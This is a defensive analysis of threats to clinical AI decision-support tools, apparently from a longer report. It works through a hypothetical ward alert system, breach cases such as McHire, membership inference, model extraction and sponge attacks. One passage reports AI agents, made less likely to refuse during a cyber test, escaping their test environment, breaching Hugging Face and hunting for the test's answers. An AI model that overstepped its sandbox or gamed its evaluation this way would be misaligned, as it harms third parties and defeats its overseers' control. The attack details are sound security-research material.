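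They found 18 threats, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. Conventional threats were the majority even though the search covered only the machine-learning parts. The exact proportion means little because it depends on how finely one divides the threats. For example, the paper lists data poisoning once for the flow of training data and again for the process that prepares the data. But the result supports the case against using an AI-only catalogue.

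Four experts from the researchers' professional networks reviewed the work and agreed that the threats were relevant. The review did not test whether the list was complete, and three of the experts named threats that were missing: insiders, human error, physical attacks, further cases of privilege escalation, and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these were not specific to machine learning, although they accepted that some deserved another look. Their answer is unconvincing for backdoors, which NIST lists as an attack on machine learning, and for insiders, who may control the training labels. The study identifies threats but does not rank them or propose defences.

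### Separating intrusion from its effects

STRIDE includes both means of attack and their effects. Spoofing and elevation of privilege are mostly ways to gain access, and repudiation makes it harder to establish who did something. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service cause the direct damage. A team that lists "hacking" and "theft of records" as separate threats is treating a cause and its consequence as alternatives.

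Suppose, in the ward illustration, that an intruder gets into the vendor's support account on Monday. The intruder copies patient records that night, raises the threshold on Wednesday and encrypts the server on Friday. Staff notice on Friday, when the scores stop. If the hospital restores the server from Thursday's backup, the service returns with the raised threshold, and the staff may well believe the incident is over.

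The master table for the illustration therefore has one row for each effect and records any intrusion under "access needed".

| Threat | Entry point | Access needed | Property violated | Visible sign | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of patient records | Patient record or vendor's training copy | Staff login or support account | Confidentiality | Unusual downloads in the logs | Exposure of private details |
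| Theft of the model file | Model server | Administrator login or support account | Confidentiality | Unusual file access in the logs | Loss of a trade secret; easier planning of evasion |
| Model extraction | Direct connection to the model server | Permission to send many queries | Confidentiality | High or odd query traffic | An approximate copy of the model, with similar results |
| Membership inference | Direct connection to the model server | Query access and details of one person | Confidentiality | Probably none | Disclosure that the person was in the training data |
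| Encrypted server | Model server | Administrator login or support account | Availability | Scores stop; ransom demand | Staff recognise about 0.45 fewer deteriorating patients in time each day |
| Flood of requests | Model server | Network connection, no login | Availability | Late or missing scores | As for an encrypted server while scores are missing |
| Energy-latency attack | Input to the model server | Ability to submit chosen inputs | Availability | Slow scores at normal traffic levels | Late alerts, if computing time depends on the input |
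| Severed laboratory feed | Laboratory feed | Access to the link | Availability of results, then integrity of scores | Old time stamps | Scores that ignore new blood results |
| Blocked alerts | Alert display | Access to the display or ward network | Availability | Scores above the threshold without alerts | Nurses do not learn of high scores |
| False bedside reading | Monitor or keyboard | Physical access or a ward login | Integrity | Patient looks worse than the record | A missed case |
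| Altered results | Laboratory feed, patient record or feature preparation | Write access to one of them | Integrity | Values differ from the laboratory's own copy | Missed cases; wrong treatment if doctors read the same values |
| Changed threshold | Threshold settings | Administrator login or support account | Integrity | Far fewer or far more alerts | Missed cases, or staff who ignore constant alarms |
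| Corrupted outcome labels | Outcome labels | Ward login and time | Integrity | None until retraining, perhaps none then | A new model that overlooks sick patients |
| Replaced model or backdoor | Retraining or vendor support | Vendor's systems, source code or support account | Integrity | File differs from the approved version, unless the vendor approved a bad one | Wrong scores for everyone or for chosen patients |
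| Forged order to ignore alerts | Nurse | A believable message | Integrity of instructions | Alerts without responses | Unused warnings |
| Erased log | Model server | Administrator login or support account | Integrity of the log | A gap in the log | No way to tell which scores to trust |

The support account appears in six of the sixteen rows. Somebody who stole it could carry out two thefts, cause an outage, change the threshold, replace the model and erase the log. Protecting the account would reduce all six risks, but not those from the visitor with the sensor or the forged message. A list sorted only by effect would not show that the six attacks have a defence in common.

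The visible signs also differ by property. Everyone on the ward notices when a server has been encrypted, but staff will detect most of the integrity threats only if they compare data, for example by checking a blood value against the laboratory's copy. Several signs in the table depend on logs or checks that the hospital may not have. In that case the team should enter "none" for now, because nobody would see the sign.

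### Finding gaps and duplicates

The simplest way to find gaps is to compare the table with the diagram. Every part should appear as an entry point at least once, or the team should record why it does not. The team can also check the table against the six attacker profiles in the system description. If no row covers what the person being scored could do, for instance, the team has probably thought only about outsiders. It can also go through NIST's list of attacker capabilities and check which row involves control of the source code or the training labels.

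A team can also find attacks by reversing those it has already listed. If it has written "raised threshold", it should also consider a lowered one, which would bury true alerts among false alarms. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which someone produces so many false positives that the people monitoring a system cannot keep up. Finally, the team should compare its list with two outside catalogues, one of AI attacks and one of conventional attacks, since neither kind covers the whole tool.

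Embrace The Red recommends trying to find at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset. This is a useful prompt in a meeting but a poor standard for the finished list, because people will invent weak threats to fill empty categories.

Duplicates often arise when the same attack has several purposes. NIST's index for predictive AI has 16 entries but only 13 different names, and model poisoning appears three times under three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that such overlaps make the taxonomy less practical. NIST separates them because an attacker can use the same method to spoil a model or to steer it. But a hospital doesn't need three rows for an attack if the entry point, signs and defences are the same.

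Analysts should merge two rows of the threat table when the rows differ only in how the intruder got in. For example, encrypting the server is one threat, whether the intruder uses an administrator's login or the support account. They should keep two rows separate when the signs or defences differ. Theft of the model file and model extraction both give the attacker a model, but the first is countered by protecting the file and the second by limiting queries, and neither defence stops the other attack.

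### When software generates the list

Software can apply the categories to a diagram automatically, which avoids some gaps but produces a long list to review. Husky AI, the practice project from 2020, was a small image classifier that recognised huskies. Its creator drew the system in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which listed 96 possible threats. Embrace The Red reports that many of the entries were repetitive, and that engineers commonly complain about the noise and the time a review takes. But the tool also flagged issues that a person might overlook.

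The author chose nine threats for practical attack tests, partly because they were interesting from a machine-learning point of view, so the other 87 were not necessarily worthless. Some of the nine came from brainstorming and not necessarily from the software. An appendix records 19 significant threats, several of which concern ordinary remote logins. The exercise covered one small system and one reviewer, so it does not establish a general rate of false suggestions.

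The appendix shows a practical way to handle a long list of threats, giving each one a category, a description, the state of its defences and an idea for testing it. The author also openly accepted some risks, including theft of the model file, because the model would have been published anyway if it had not been too large to upload. A hospital could require every generated entry to name an entry point, the access needed and a specific harm before anyone discusses it. In the ward illustration, "tampering with the model server" would not meet this requirement, but "someone with the support account replaces the model, and sick patients get low scores" would. A language model can now write a long list in seconds and fill in these fields with plausible text, so a person who knows the ward still has to check whether each route exists.

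## Intrusion and data theft

Intrusion means unauthorised access to the systems that hold or run a tool. What intruders can do depends on which login or machine they reach. In the ward illustration, a nurse's login gives access to patients' records, while an administrator's login or the vendor's support account gives control of the model and the alert threshold.

### How intruders get in

Stealing credentials is a simple way in. People type their passwords into fake login pages, reuse them on other sites, or lose them to malware that copies whatever the browser has stored. When an attacker uses the stolen credentials, the hospital's logs show what looks like an ordinary staff login.

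In the illustration, the process that prepares the data uses its own login to read 38,400 sets of values a day from the patient record. A thief who used that login to copy the latest values of all 400 inpatients once would add about 1% to the day's reads. An alarm based only on the volume of data would probably miss this, but a login from an unfamiliar computer would stand out.

An exposed service is software that people outside the organisation can reach, such as a remote maintenance page or an interface that accepts queries to a model. If it has a flaw or still uses its default password, an intruder may be able to get in without stealing anything first. The model server in the illustration can calculate scores without an internet connection. If the team finds one, it is probably there for vendor support, and the vendor's staff may log in from computers that the hospital does not own or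 check.

An attacker can also get into the server through a model file. The vendor delivers each retrained model as a file, and some common formats can contain code that runs when a server opens the file. Whoever wrote that code gains the same rights as the model server without a password. A file with no such code can still contain an altered model, which changes predictions but gives nobody access to the server. A scan for malicious code would find the embedded code but not the altered model.

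An intruder can also use one login to find another. Suppose an administrator once logged in to a ward computer to repair it, and the computer stored the password. Someone who controls that computer can then use the administrator's password to get into the model server. An intruder who starts with a nurse's password can therefore reach the alert threshold, even though the diagram has no arrow between them.

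### Evidence from attacks on healthcare

In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (August 2026), Rahi, Siddika and colleagues tried to establish which methods healthcare attackers use. They studied 25 attacker groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns, and collected every technique that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue links to each. This gave 1,214 records of 333 different techniques from 2017 to 2024. They added 679 software vulnerabilities that CISA lists as exploited in real attacks and that they judged relevant to healthcare.

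The counts support the routes described above. Fifteen of the 44 entities exploited a service open to the public, 12 used valid accounts, 11 sent emails with malicious attachments, and 16 relied on someone opening a malicious file. The counts for several other techniques differ between the text and the main table, so small differences in rank mean little.

The researchers included an entity if at least one authoritative source confirmed that it had targeted healthcare, and they then recorded all its documented techniques, whatever the target. The corpus therefore describes what groups that have attacked healthcare are known to be able to do, and its figures are not counts of attacks on hospitals. Four well-documented groups supply 292 of the technique links, about a quarter of the total.

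Rahi and colleagues conclude that attackers have become stealthier. They report that "persistence", the methods intruders use to keep their access, fell from 11.2% of technique use to zero, and "initial access" from 9.0% to zero. They suggest that attackers switched to using valid accounts. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password has still gained initial access, so a fall to zero probably reflects how the researchers counted.

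The dates are one likely cause. The researchers dated each technique by when MITRE created the catalogue entry for the earliest entity linked to it. They acknowledge that this approximates when somebody documented the behaviour, not when attackers first used it. If the yearly shares count each technique only in its first year, a zero may mean only that no new technique of that kind entered the corpus that year. The size of the supposed shift is also unclear. Methods of avoiding detection account for 15–20% of technique use every year in the results section, but more than a quarter in the discussion.

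The study also gives an average campaign length of 517 days, based on five campaigns. The researchers excluded two others that they recorded as lasting zero days, and including them would lower the average to 369 days. They call 517 days a lower bound because undisclosed intrusions are missing from the data, but those could have been shorter or longer. Some of the documented campaigns still lasted long enough to matter for a model that learns. If the vendor in the ward illustration retrained its model once a year, an intruder who stayed for 517 days would be present for at least one retraining.

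Rahi and colleagues link their findings to AI by mapping ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS. MITRE publishes 33 cross-references between the two catalogues. The researchers matched the remaining techniques themselves, by similarity of purpose, and state that these matches are weaker. Only six of the 23 techniques in their main priority table have a direct cross-reference from MITRE. They did not observe any of the 44 entities attacking a clinical AI system, although they write in one summary table that they had "shown" these entities to reach such systems.

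In one example, they map a common technique, "Tool", to the danger that someone distributes a tampered model file. In ATT&CK, this technique means that attackers obtain software for their own use, so the number of groups that do this is not evidence that any of them has planted a model.

The general argument is still plausible, because clinical AI runs on ordinary servers with ordinary logins. Rahi and colleagues also point out that stealing credentials for ordinary hospital systems produces a data breach, while stealing them for the platform that manages a diagnostic model could lead to poorer advice at the bedside, with no visible system event. But they do not estimate how often this happens. They also acknowledge that the catalogue has little information on what attackers do before an intrusion, and that their method assigns most vulnerabilities to a single technique, the exploitation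 of public services.

### The McHire hiring system

In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry gained access to applicants' data in McHire, a system that many McDonald's restaurants use to screen job applicants. Paradox.ai built McHire and supplies a chatbot, Olivia, that collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry describe what they did in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh.

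1. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the chatbot. It failed, apparently because the bot could only give preset replies.
2. They found a login page for restaurant owners, with a small link for Paradox.ai's own staff. They entered "123456" as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.
3. The account showed them how the system worked but contained no real applicants. They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and watched their application from the employer's side.
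4. They noticed that their browser requested the application by a number, about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the server returned a stranger's details.

The flaw in the last step is an insecure direct object reference. The server checked that the user had logged in, but not that they had a right to the record they requested. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, the stage each application had reached, and a token for logging in as the applicant. An intruder might have been able to use the token to alter an application as well as read it, but the researchers don't report trying this.

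The headline figure of 64 million applicants is uncertain. Paradox.ai said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records did not belong to a candidate and held no personal information. If so, fewer than 32 million of the roughly 64 million records could have contained personal information. Paradox.ai had an obvious interest in a low figure, but the number of records alone does not establish how many people were affected. The company also said that the researchers retrieved seven records, five of them with personal information, and that nobody else had used the account, which would make the actual disclosure much smaller than the potential one.

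According to Paradox.ai, nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and the company should have shut it down. It had since tightened its password rules without updating this account, and its penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had missed the flaw. The login stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it.

This case would be easy to overlook in a threat model that concentrated on the chatbot. In the ward illustration, it would be useful to ask whether the vendor still has a demonstration account from when it sold the tool, and whether that account can open real patients' records. Even with a strong password, the account would be dangerous if the server returned any record whose number the user supplied. Customers can't assume that the vendor has checked for these problems. A security adviser told Communications of the ACM that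 default passwords often survive because the customer and vendor each expect the other to change them.

Krebs on Security (2025) reported that in June 2025 malware copied hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. The malware also took the login for the company's single sign-on system, which gives access to many services, and a browser cookie due to expire in December 2025.

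Such a cookie tells a service that the user has already logged in, so a thief may be able to use it to bypass the password and any second check. It is unclear whether this one still worked, because a service can reject a cookie before it expires. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords were still valid and that it had required single sign-on with an additional login check since 2020. Krebs on Security does not report that anyone used the stolen credentials to enter a customer's account. Its review found that similar malware had also infected another employee's computer in late 2024.

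Paradox.ai passed two security audits in 2019, the year someone last used the test account. The company told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time. A hospital that accepts a vendor's certificate should therefore ask whether the audit covered contractors, test accounts and the support team.

### Model repositories and AI agents

A vendor may build its product from other people's models and datasets. Many developers get these from Hugging Face, a sharing platform. In July 2026 an intruder reached part of Hugging Face's internal systems and, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the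 breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset uploaded to the platform. Processing the dataset gave the attacker control of a server. In the ward illustration, any outside file the vendor opens during retraining raises the same concern. The repository therefore belongs in the vendor's diagram as an external entity, with a trust boundary between it and the computers that hold patients' records.

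An AI agent system carried out the attack from start to finish. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions.

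The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit well with attacker profiles based on a person's motive, because nobody at OpenAI needed to have a grudge against Hugging Face, or to want its data, for it to happen. A threat model should therefore include agents that outsiders run and any that the hospital or vendor runs. In the ward illustration, an agent that the vendor used to diagnose faults might have access to the support account. The team would need to know what the agent could do with that account if it pursued its task in an unexpected way.

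Agents also produce a lot of evidence to examine. Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events, according to The Indian Express. At one minute per event, an analyst would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read it. The company used AI to analyse the log instead. A commercial model refused the queries because it could not distinguish the investigators from attackers, so the company switched to an open model on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

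### Does an attack on the model need an intrusion first?

In all these cases, someone got in by conventional means, and in the McHire case the one attack aimed at the AI failed. Jaal (2024) goes further in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology that preceded the study by Jaal and Bahsi. The thesis claims that AI-specific attacks always need some form of conventional attack first. If that were true, a hospital that kept intruders out could largely ignore attacks on machine learning.

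The claim depends heavily on the system Jaal chose to model. The thesis treats the patient's sensors and their controller as trusted, and places the patient and the phone app in one trusted zone. Under those assumptions, an attacker has to break into something to reach the model, for example by intercepting messages between the hospital's central system and the model. The work is conceptual, so Jaal did not test whether other routes existed.

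There are documented attacks that did not need one. Vassilev and colleagues describe three cases of poisoning through ordinary channels:

- In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users taught it unacceptable behaviour, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt the filter that learned to recognise spam.
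- People submitted altered samples of a type of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that type.

In each case, the attackers used a channel that the owner had opened to them, and the owner kept updating the model with what came in. Ordinary use can therefore give attackers some control over training, which poisoning requires. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because of that requirement, and none of the three systems was a medical tool.

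The ward illustration gives different answers for different people.

| Attacker | What they can already do | Attack that needs no intrusion | What they still cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Move or remove their own sensor | A false reading that changes their own score | Other patients' scores |
| Nurse | Enter readings and outcome notes | Wrong inputs today, wrong labels for the next model | Model file and threshold |
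| Customer of an online version of the model | Send queries and see scores | Membership inference and model extraction | Stored training records |
| Programmer at the vendor | Change the training code | A backdoor in the next model | Inputs from most patients |
| Outsider | Nothing | None against the model | Every part of the tool, without an intrusion or an accomplice |

The thesis classes insiders as a conventional threat, so Jaal could reply that a nurse who enters false labels is carrying out a conventional attack. But if conventional attacks include misusing a genuine login and putting a sensor on the wrong wrist, the claim is true by definition. A hospital could no longer conclude from it that better passwords and firewalls would stop these people.

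The claim is roughly right for outsiders attacking a closed system such as the ward tool. It fails for public hiring tools, for online models whose paying customers already have the right to query them, and for anyone whose job includes supplying the data. Jaal comes close to saying this in the thesis, noting that membership inference requires the right to query the model.

### Stolen records and leaked information

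In a data breach, somebody usually obtains stored records. In the ward illustration, the thief copies patients' names, blood results and notes, and knows that they are genuine. A model can also leak information through its predictions, even if the database stays secure. The attacker can then only infer facts about a person or the model, and those inferences may be wrong.

Encrypting the records would help against someone who copies the disk, but not against someone who infers information about the records from the model's predictions, because the model was trained on the decrypted data and its predictions are meant to be read.

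For most hospitals, the stored records are a more valuable target than the model. An intruder who has reached the database has no reason to infer its contents from a model. Leakage of training data through a model matters most when outsiders are allowed to query the model but not see the data, or when the owner shares the model itself. Rahi and colleagues built their healthcare corpus from a catalogue of conventional attack methods, so it can't show how common attacks that infer training data from models are.

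### Membership inference

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have most or all of the person's record. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. Suppose the ward tool's model gives an unusual patient a score of 0.97 out of 1, and the patient did deteriorate. If models usually give such patients about 0.6, the higher score suggests that this model was trained on that patient's record.

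In the simplest method, the attacker guesses that a person's record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a set limit, such as the model's average error on training examples. A more elaborate method uses "shadow models", which are imitations of the target model. The attacker trains many of them, some with a given record and some without it, and learns how their outputs differ. This can require thousands of models and a large supply of similar data.

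In a 2025 review, Vassilev and colleagues describe LiRA, an attack that takes less computation because it needs fewer shadow models, and a later attack that trains only one additional model. Other attacks need only the final category, such as "alert" or "no alert", so a vendor that hides the exact score makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues also report that the simple threshold and the computationally intensive shadow models perform similarly when the attacker can tolerate few false positives, so an attack that takes more computation isn't necessarily more reliable.

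What a person's membership in the training data reveals depends on whose records the data contains. Membership shows only that someone was once a patient at a large hospital if the model was trained on every inpatient there, but it reveals a diagnosis if the model was trained only on people with a rare disease.

### How certain is a membership test?

A membership test can be hard to interpret because its reliability depends on how many of the people tested are members. Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. The table shows the results for 100,000 people.

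| Share who are members | Members | Members flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 999 | 10 out of 1,009, about 1% |
| Half | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 out of 5,500, about 91% |

The test and the model are the same in both rows. When members are rare, false flags outnumber true ones, just as false alarms outnumber true alerts in the ward illustration. If *p* is the share of members, the general formula is:

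chance of membership after a flag = 0.10*p* / (0.10*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

Members are ten times as likely as non-members to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten. Odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, and even odds become 10 to 1. A flagged person is more likely than not to be a member if the share of members exceeds 1 in 11.

This limits what an attacker can learn about a stranger. If the attacker knows that someone spent a week in the hospital last year, the prior chance of membership is much higher, but in the ward example the attacker already knows most of what membership would reveal. The dangerous case is a small group in which membership reveals something new. For example, an employer might know that about half of the patients at a certain clinic joined a study of an inherited disease. If this test flagged an employee from that group, the employer could be 91%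 sure that the employee had joined.

The attacker learns much less when a person isn't flagged. If half the people are members, someone who isn't flagged has about a 48% chance of being a member, because the test misses nine members out of ten. Repeating the same query doesn't help if the model gives the same answer each time.

A single accuracy figure can hide all this. On a sample in which half the people are members, the test above is right 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A test that catches 50% of members and wrongly flags 41% of the others is equally accurate, but only 55% of the people it flags are members. A vendor that reports an accuracy "close to chance" has therefore not shown that patients are safe. The hospital should ask how many members an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging very few other people.

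### Reconstruction

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the content of a record, and can work even on published averages. Suppose, in the ward illustration, that the hospital reports an average potassium level of 4.2 for ten patients, and an average of 4.1 for the remaining nine after one goes home. The ten values add up to 42 and the nine to 36.9, so the patient who left had a level of 5.1. Early research generalised this idea to large numbers of overlapping statistics. The first attack needed an impractical number of queries, but later researchers reduced that number considerably.

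The information an attacker can extract from a trained model depends on what the attacker already knows. Vassilev and colleagues describe one attack that recovers a training record if the attacker already has all the others, which is rarely realistic. Another recovers training examples from the internal numbers of certain neural networks, so a stolen model file can expose patients whose records the thief never accessed. A third, model inversion, produces a typical example of a category, such as the values for a typical deteriorating patient, who may not match any real person.

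Neural networks can leak records partly because they memorise some of their training data. Theoretical work cited in the review found that a model must memorise some data to achieve nearly the best possible accuracy. One reason is that a rare case may have no similar examples from which the model could learn a general rule. Patients with the most unusual conditions could therefore be the most exposed.

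In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. As Jaal recounts, they showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The attacker enters the known details with each possible genetic variant and checks which variant gives a dose closest to the patient's actual dose.

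Researchers call this attribute inference, because the attacker fills in a missing part of a record. It can work on people who were never in the training data, since the relationship between genes and dose holds for patients in general. Deleting a patient's record from the training set might therefore not protect that patient. The study doesn't give a success rate for present-day tools. In the ward illustration, many combinations of pulse, oxygen and blood results could produce the same score, so an attacker might get only a rough estimate of a missing result.

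A related attack, property inference, targets the group instead of an individual. A competitor might query a model to estimate what share of a hospital's patients have a drug addiction, without identifying any of them. The review cites several studies that tried to prevent this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about any one record, and got negative results.

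### Model extraction

Model extraction uses queries to copy a model or learn details of it. Simple models can be easy to copy. Suppose the ward tool used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With 20 inputs, the model would have 21 unknown numbers. Each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for all of them. If the attacker could see exact scores and change every input through a patient's record, this would take about five hours at one score every 15 minutes. A direct connection to the server would probably reduce that to seconds.

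Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research finding that exact extraction is impossible, and that even an equivalent copy requires a prohibitive amount of computation. These results concern the general problem and do not mean that a simple model like the one above is safe. An attacker may also be satisfied with a copy that is right most of the time, which they can make by training a new model on the answers and choosing the queries that will teach them the most. Other researchers have recovered models from physical traces, such as the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off as it calculates.

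In the ward illustration, an attacker planning evasion could test thousands of false readings against the copy on their own computer, and the hospital would see none of those tests. A stolen model file would serve the same purpose without copying errors, so an intrusion that appears to end with the theft of a file may only be preparation for a later attack on the predictions.

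## Denial of service

An attacker can stop a decision-support tool without having a copy of its model or understanding its predictions. In the ward illustration, the attacker could flood the network, encrypt or delete the tool's systems, cut off a data feed or supplier, or give the model more computation than it can finish.

### Four ways to stop the tool

A flood overloads a network connection or server with so many messages that genuine ones arrive late or not at all. The messages can be meaningless, and the sender needs no login. Attackers often send them from thousands of computers at once, so blocking one sender does little to reduce the flood. The illustrative ward tool runs inside the hospital, so a flood from the internet might block the vendor's support connection without interrupting the scores. An infected computer inside the hospital could flood the server too, and a filter on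 the internet connection would not stop that traffic.

Ransomware attackers encrypt files and demand payment for restoring them. They may also threaten to publish stolen data, so a single attack can violate both confidentiality and availability. If they delete the files instead, the victim cannot recover them by paying. The hospital in the illustration could ask the vendor for a clean copy of the model, but it would also have to restore the alert threshold and the rules for filling gaps in the data, which the vendor may not have.

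An attack on a supplier can stop the tool without any attack on the hospital itself. The laboratory feed is the obvious example, but the tool may have other dependencies that nobody thinks of as data. If the ward tool had to contact the vendor each morning to confirm its licence, an attack on the vendor could stop the scores.

Exhausting the model's computation takes the fewest messages, because each one is expensive to answer.

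### Partial outages and stale scores

A tool can lose one part and keep running. If the laboratory feed in the ward illustration stops at midnight, the tool reuses the last known blood results and still produces scores with current timestamps. By noon, those blood results are at least 12 hours old. The scores gradually become wrong, and nurses may not notice because many patients have blood tests only once a day.

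| What stops | What the ward sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The last list of scores, if the display doesn't clear it | The time of the latest score |
| Laboratory feed | New scores based on old blood results | The age of each input |
| Link to the alert display | No alerts | A regular test message |
| Nothing, but requests are queuing | Scores that arrive late | The time of the measurements beside the time of the score |

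Staff can easily mistake a broken link to the display for a quiet shift. In the illustration, the whole hospital gets about 22 alerts a day. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, a four-hour period with no alerts happens by chance about 3% of the time, so someone watching the hospital-wide count would soon become suspicious. But a ward of 25 patients would get only about 1.4 alerts a day and none at all on one day in four, so its nurses could not tell from the silence that anything was wrong.

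### Energy-latency attacks

An energy-latency attack uses inputs, called sponge examples, that require an unusually large amount of computation from the model. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), they maximise the computation needed for a prediction without changing the predicted category. A hospital that checked only whether the scores were right would not detect the attack.

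*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, explains that the time and energy needed for a prediction depend mainly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. Many of the intermediate values inside a neural network are zero, and some hardware saves time by skipping them. A sponge example produces fewer zeros, so the hardware can skip less. Language models are vulnerable in another way because they process text in small pieces. An input that splits into more pieces, or leads to a longer answer, takes more steps.

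*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* reports that the first study of sponge examples found they increased energy use and response time by about 30 times on language-processing models whose inner workings the attackers knew. In a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about one millisecond to several seconds. The very short baseline accounts for much of that thousands-fold increase, so a tool that normally takes half a second would not necessarily slow down by the same factor.

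The 2026 paper attacks spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses. More pulses use more energy on the specialised chips that run these models. The researchers designed some inputs for individual cases, as well as universal attacks that an attacker can prepare once and reuse. They tested three networks and converted the results into energy use on a Loihi chip. Few hospital servers would use such a chip, so a ward team could not apply the results directly.

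An attacker who controls part of the training data can build the slowdown into the model, a method called sponge poisoning. In the ward example, ordinary patients' data would then take longer to process, and blocking outside senders would not help.

It is less clear how much an attacker needs to know. The 2025 survey describes many white-box attacks, each designed for a particular setting or type of model. But Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that access to a public interface may be enough, and the translation test supports this. For the ward tool, the type of model matters more than the attacker's knowledge. Logistic regression with 20 inputs does the same 20 multiplications whatever the values are, so an attacker has almost nothing to exploit. If the vendor added a language model to summarise doctors' notes, a long or oddly written note could take a lot of computation to process. The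 team can test this by timing the tool on the strangest inputs it accepts.

### How one request a second can overload the server

The ward tool in the illustration scores 400 patients every 15 minutes, an average of 0.44 requests a second. Suppose each request takes 0.5 seconds on one worker, a program that handles one request at a time. The worker is then busy 22% of the time.

Now someone with a direct connection to the model server sends one hostile request a second, and each takes 2 seconds to process.

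work arriving per second = (0.44 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) = 2.22 seconds

unfinished work added per second = 2.22 − 1 = 1.22 seconds

After ten minutes, the worker has about 733 seconds of unfinished work. If it handles requests in order, a patient's request arriving then will wait about 12 minutes. If the attack continues, the delay soon passes 15 minutes, and the tool requests a patient's next score before the previous one has arrived. If the attack stops after ten minutes, the worker needs another 16 minutes to clear the backlog, because ordinary requests keep coming.

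A limit on the number of requests could miss this attack completely. The worker can finish two ordinary requests a second, so an administrator might sensibly set the limit at two, but the attack brings the total to only 1.44 a second. If a sponge example took 15 seconds, 30 times as long as an ordinary request, sending one every 19 seconds would use up all the spare capacity while adding only 12% to the usual number of requests.

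Kiribuchi and colleagues suggest stopping any request that exceeds a set limit on time or energy. In the illustration, a one-second limit would halve the computing time of each hostile request, but 1.22 seconds of work would still arrive every second, so the queue would keep growing. To prevent this, the limit would have to be below 0.78 seconds, which is not much more than a genuine request needs. A stopped request also ends in an error, so a patient whose data took longer than the limit to process would get no score. A limit on the total computing time each sender can use would address the problem more directly.

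An attacker who could only alter patient records could not add requests, because the tool sends one scoring request per patient every 15 minutes. Even if all 400 requests took 2 seconds each, the worker would be busy 89% of the time and could still keep up on average.

### Attacks on suppliers

Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals in south-east London, suffered a ransomware attack on 3 June 2024. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) counts the appointments that the two most affected hospital trusts postponed. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) gives the figures for the second week.

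| Week after the attack | Outpatient appointments postponed | Elective procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10–16 June) | 1,294 | 320 |
| 8 (22–28 July) | 1,074 | 52 |
| 12 (19–25 August) | 21 | 4 |
| 16 (16–22 September) | 6 | 5 |

The procedures postponed in the second week included 111 cancer treatments. NHS England reported that 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures had been postponed by the end of week 16. Recovery was uneven, as weekly postponements fell by 84% for procedures but only 17% for outpatient appointments between the second and eighth weeks.

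These figures leave out patients whom doctors treated without timely results. King's College Hospital trust confirmed that one patient died unexpectedly during the attack and named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors, according to BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Losing a feed can therefore contribute to patient harm even when the hospital itself is not the target. In the ward illustration, a similar attack could leave the alert tool running on old blood results for weeks.

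A supplier can cause disruption without handling medical data. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao et al., 2025) mentions the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments for US healthcare providers, as an example of national disruption. Payment problems can affect patients directly. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar et al., 2026), a review of harm from such attacks, found online posts about prescription prices that rose sharply because discount coupons had stopped working.

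### Ransomware and patient deaths

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the most informative estimate of deaths. The researchers linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left during the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, so the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, and measured the difference between the two comparisons.

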